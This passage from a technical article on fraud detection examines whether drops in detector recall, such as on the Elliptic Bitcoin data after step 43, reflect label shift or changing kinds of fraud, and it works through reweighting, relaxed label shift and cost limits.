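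Maganti gives two reasons for calling it a prior shift. The first is that a decision boundary suited to a high fraud rate leaves borderline frauds on the wrong side when the rate drops. But the boundary didn't move, so under label shift the same share of frauds would still be on the right side. A lower base rate calls for a higher threshold, but recall falls only if someone raises the threshold. The second reason is that the distance between each step's features and the training features stayed nearly flat, between 0.20 and 0.31. That distance covers all the transactions in a step, and the illicit ones are a small minority, so they could change completely without changing it much.

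The licit transactions seem to have changed as well. Judging from Maganti's figures, the graph network flagged about 9% of licit transactions at step 42 and 26% at step 49. At step 49 it flagged only 4% of the illicit ones, so flagging the same number of transactions at random would have worked better.

### What happened at step 43

Weber and colleagues report that a dark market, an online marketplace for illegal goods, suddenly closed at step 43, and that every method they tested did badly afterwards. They don't name the market. Šafář, Pluskal and colleagues (2026) worked out in *The Enemy of Reproducibility is Opacity* that the data run from January 2016 to October 2017, which puts step 43 in about the middle of July 2017. Police took AlphaBay, then the largest dark market, offline earlier that month, so it is the most likely candidate. Maganti attributes the drop in performance to events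 in early 2019, which is more than a year after the data end.

Maganti recommends retraining on recent labels. Weber and colleagues had already tried this. They retrained a random forest on the true labels after every test step, but it still couldn't reliably catch the new illicit transactions. Steps 43 to 47 contain only about 77 illicit transactions in total, so there was very little to learn from. *GuiltyWalker* added features that measure how far a transaction is from known illicit ones along the chain of payments. These raised F1 after the closure by 10 to 16 percentage points on average.

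The dataset has been heavily criticised this year. Šafář and colleagues reconstructed most of its undocumented features and found that many describe a transaction's Bitcoin addresses using activity that continues past the end of the test period. Many addresses also appear in both the training and the test data. Since the labels come from the addresses too, a detector can do well by recognising addresses it has seen before. Maganti trained the graph networks without any test-period transactions but kept the original features, so this problem remains.

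The high recall before step 43 may therefore have depended more on familiar addresses than on general signs of illicit behaviour. Recall fell when those addresses became inactive. That would still be a change in the positives, so the diagnosis would still be correct. But Elliptic's investigators may also have identified different kinds of criminals in the later months, in which case the labelled positives changed more than crime did. Nobody outside Elliptic can check, because it hasn't published which entities the labels refer to. The transactions within a step are also linked and took place within three hours of each other, so the 55 missed at step 49 could be the work of a few people, and the seven bad steps in a row are better evidence than any one of them.

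### Recall can change while the base rate stays the same

Liang, Trimborn and van Giersbergen (2026), in *Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics*, studied addresses instead of transactions, using Elmougy and Liu's extension of the dataset. The base rate hardly changed, from 5.4% illicit in the training period to 5.3% in the test period. A random forest had a recall of 79% when the training and test addresses came from the same months, but only 20% when all the test addresses had first appeared after the training period. The recall of a logistic regression rose from 6% to 52%, though its figures imply that false positives also rose, from about 0.4% to 12%. Liang and colleagues fitted new models for each comparison, so this isn't a test of one fixed detector, but it suggests that the same change in the data can raise recall for one model and lower it for another.

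Card payments provide a similar case. Thimonier, Popineau and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Evaluation of Anomaly Detection Methods for Fraud Detection*, trained boosted trees on a French bank's payments from 2018 and tested them on other payments from 2018 and 2020. The bank keeps its fraud rate confidential, but a change in that rate alone (label shift) would have left the area under the ROC curve unchanged. Instead, the area fell from 0.90 to 0.66 in one country and from 0.94 to 0.76 in the other. The pandemic had changed how people shop online, and fraudsters may have changed their behaviour too. Some of the drop could also come from the data, because the 2018 payments belong to a dataset covering 2018 and 2019, and the 2020 payments to a separate one covering 2020 and 2021.

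Thimonier and colleagues also tested anomaly detectors, which learn only what legitimate payments look like and flag whatever doesn't fit. In principle, a new kind of fraud shouldn't make them less accurate. ECOD, one of the most stable, had an area under the ROC curve of 0.62 in both years in the first country, which isn't much better than guessing. Others got clearly worse, as one would expect if legitimate payments had changed. Adding ECOD to the boosted trees wouldn't have helped much, because the frauds that ECOD caught and the trees missed made up only 3% of all frauds.

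### The dispute over ROC curves

These cases bear on the dispute described earlier, in which Webb and Ting disagreed with Fawcett and Flach over whether a ROC curve measured at one base rate predicts performance at another. Webb and Ting warned about two situations in their 2005 paper. In the first, which the golfer illustrates, the features cause the class. In the second, a class has subclasses that grow or shrink at different rates. Fawcett and Flach deal mostly with the golfer in their reply, and they concede the point about subclasses.

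The Elliptic data fit Fawcett and Flach's description of a suitable problem, because criminals produce illicit transactions and not the reverse, yet recall still collapsed. Knowing that the class causes the features is a reason to expect label shift when nothing else has happened, such as when builders discard negatives at random or honest shopping picks up before a holiday, but a poor one when a market closes or a new scam appears. Webb and Ting's warning about subclasses therefore seems more important for fraud.

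### Sensitivity and prevalence in medicine

A test's sensitivity (the medical term for recall) and specificity (the share of healthy people who test negative) can vary with prevalence, although textbooks often treat both as fixed. Leeflang, Rutjes and colleagues (2013) examined this in *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, using 23 meta-analyses that covered 416 studies. Between the lowest and highest prevalence within a meta-analysis, sensitivity or specificity changed by 0 to 40 percentage points. The change was statistically significant in 8 of the 23. Specificity tended to be lower where the disease was more common, while sensitivity showed no consistent trend.

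The way patients reach the test changes prevalence, sensitivity and specificity all at once, so prevalence probably doesn't cause these differences directly. Family doctors send their more worrying cases to hospital, so the disease is more common there and often more advanced, which makes it easier to detect. Hospital patients without the disease often have another condition with similar symptoms, so false positives are more common too.

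A filter upstream of a fraud detector can have a similar effect. If the filter stops the obvious frauds, the frauds that reach the detector are fewer and harder to detect. The company's lull might come from such a filter, in which case recall could well be below 80%.

### Treating each kind of fraud separately

If the company knows what kinds of fraud it faces, it can make the weaker assumption that each kind still looks the same, even if the mix of kinds changes. Overall recall is then the average of the recalls for each kind, weighted by that kind's share of all fraud.

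Suppose three-quarters of the company's frauds use stolen card details and one-quarter are account takeovers, in which a criminal logs in as the customer. The detector catches 90% of stolen-card frauds and 50% of takeovers, which gives the usual 80% overall. Now suppose the surge to 2% comes entirely from extra takeovers.

| | Surge under label shift | Surge of takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen card details | 15,000 | 1,500 |
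| Takeovers | 5,000 | 18,500 |
| Recall | 80% | 53% |
| Frauds missed | 4,000 | 9,400 |
| Alerts | 20,900 | 15,500 |
| Cost per 1,000 payments (in false alarms) | 105 | 240 |

The company can simulate this surge with the earlier reweighting method. It would give each takeover in the test data a weight of 37 and each fraud with stolen card details a weight of 1, instead of the weight of 10 it gave every fraud before.

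Scores can be corrected by kind in the same way if the detector gives a separate probability for each kind of fraud. For a payment with a score of 0.10, the usual correction gives 0.53. The right figure is 0.81 if all of that 0.10 is the probability of a takeover, but still about 0.10 if it is all the probability of stolen card details. The company can estimate the new share of each kind with the multi-class methods described earlier, but only if the detector's outputs differ between the kinds.

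In this surge, the single-rate estimates of the base rate would be too low, even though they would agree with each other. The adjusted count gives 1.32% and the count of confirmed frauds gives 1.33%, when the true rate is 2%. Both divide by the old recall of 80%, so their agreement doesn't show that recall has held up. A random audit of the payments the detector let through would reveal the problem. An audit of 1,000 of these payments would find about three frauds if the fraud rate were 1.3% and recall were 80%, but it would find nine or ten in the surge of takeovers.

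In *ChequeMark*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a change of mix alone, using synthetic data on business cheque deposits. They raised the share of clients with accounts less than 18 months old from 5.6% to 20.7% while keeping the fraud rate at 2.57%. Boosted trees caught 83 of 88 frauds in the ordinary test set and 79 of 88 in the changed one. An ensemble of three models caught 80 in the changed set, which Xu and colleagues present as better robustness. The design is worth copying, but a difference of one fraud is too small to show better robustness, and even the drop from 83 to 79 could easily be due to chance. A test by kind of fraud needs a hundred or more examples of each kind.

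The best available test for a kind of fraud that doesn't exist yet is probably to leave one known kind out of the training data and measure recall on it. If a detector trained without account takeovers catches only 10% of them, the company has some idea of how much of a new kind of fraud it could miss.

### Relaxed label shift

Researchers have also tried to relax the assumption without listing kinds of fraud. One approach, relaxed label shift, lets the features of each class change by a limited amount:

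distance between q(x|y) and p(x|y) ≤ ε.

If the distance is total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give the same set of cases, recall can't change by more than ε. With an ε of 0.1 for fraud, the company's recall must stay between 70% and 90%. For the random forest on the Elliptic data, ε would have to be about 0.85, which leaves almost nothing of the original assumption.

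When positives are rare, a single ε for both classes is no use, because the limit has to be far smaller for honest payments than for fraudulent ones. An ε of 0.01 would let the false-positive rate rise from 0.5% to 1.5%, which is 10,000 extra false alarms a day.

The benchmark *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) tested 13 methods of adapting a model to new data on more than 500 pairs of datasets, with changes in both the class shares and the features. Many methods failed when the class shares changed a lot. Balancing the classes during training, and then correcting the outputs for the estimated new shares, often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points. The ordinary correction therefore seems worth making even when label shift holds only roughly, although accuracy is a poor measure of performance on one rare class.

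Another approach, sparse joint shift (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022), assumes that only the class and a few features change, while the other features keep the same relation to them. It would suit a surge that comes mainly through new accounts, if those frauds still look like earlier frauds on new accounts. Neither approach helps much with a fraud that looks like an honest payment in every feature the company records.

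### Fraudsters who adapt to the detector

The detector can also cause the positives to change. Lucas and Jurgovsky describe how fraud methods go out of date as experts learn to stop them and criminals look for weaknesses in new technology. A criminal who tries many payments can see which ones go through and make more like them.

If criminals repeat each kind of fraud in proportion to how many got through last time, recall falls even when nobody invents a new kind. In the company's ordinary mix, 75 of every 100 frauds use stolen card details and 25 are takeovers. The detector catches 90% of the first kind and 50% of the second, so it misses 7.5 frauds with stolen card details and 12.5 takeovers. Takeovers therefore make up 62.5% of the next round, and recall drops from 80% to 65%. One round later it is 54%, and it keeps falling towards 50%, the detector's recall for takeovers.

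The detector still catches the same share of each kind of fraud throughout, so testing each kind separately wouldn't reveal the problem unless the company also tracked the mix. Retraining on recent frauds may restore recall for a while, but criminals can then adapt to the new model. In practice, the drift is slower than in this calculation because some kinds of fraud take more skill or bring in less money. The calculation is still a reason to plan for the worst recall among the known kinds as well as the average.

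### Headroom for a fall in recall

The company's earlier limits were 8,000 alerts a day, a precision of at least 10% and a cost of at most 30 per 1,000 payments. A fall in recall changes the base rate at which the company breaches each limit, even if the false-positive rate stays at 0.5%.

| Recall | Alert limit holds up to | Precision limit holds from | Cost limit holds up to |
|---|---|---|---|
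| 80% | 0.38% | 0.07% | 0.50% |
| 65% | 0.47% | 0.09% | 0.29% |
| 50% | 0.61% | 0.11% | 0.20% |

The alert limit gets easier to meet as recall falls, because the detector flags fewer frauds. A company that watched only its review queue would think it had gained headroom. But the cost limit gets harder to meet, and at a recall of 50% the company reaches it at the ordinary fraud rate of 0.20%, so there is no room for the fraud rate to rise.

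Lowering the threshold helps only if the new frauds still look somewhat suspicious. Suppose the detector catches 30% of a new kind of fraud at its usual threshold, and the fraud scores follow the same bell curve as before, shifted closer to the scores of honest payments. The surge threshold of 1.91 would catch 56% of the new frauds and flag 2.8% of honest payments. If the new frauds score the same as honest payments, the lower threshold would catch only 2.8% of them, and the company would need new features or a check outside the detector, such as the stronger logins that Japan's brokers had to introduce.
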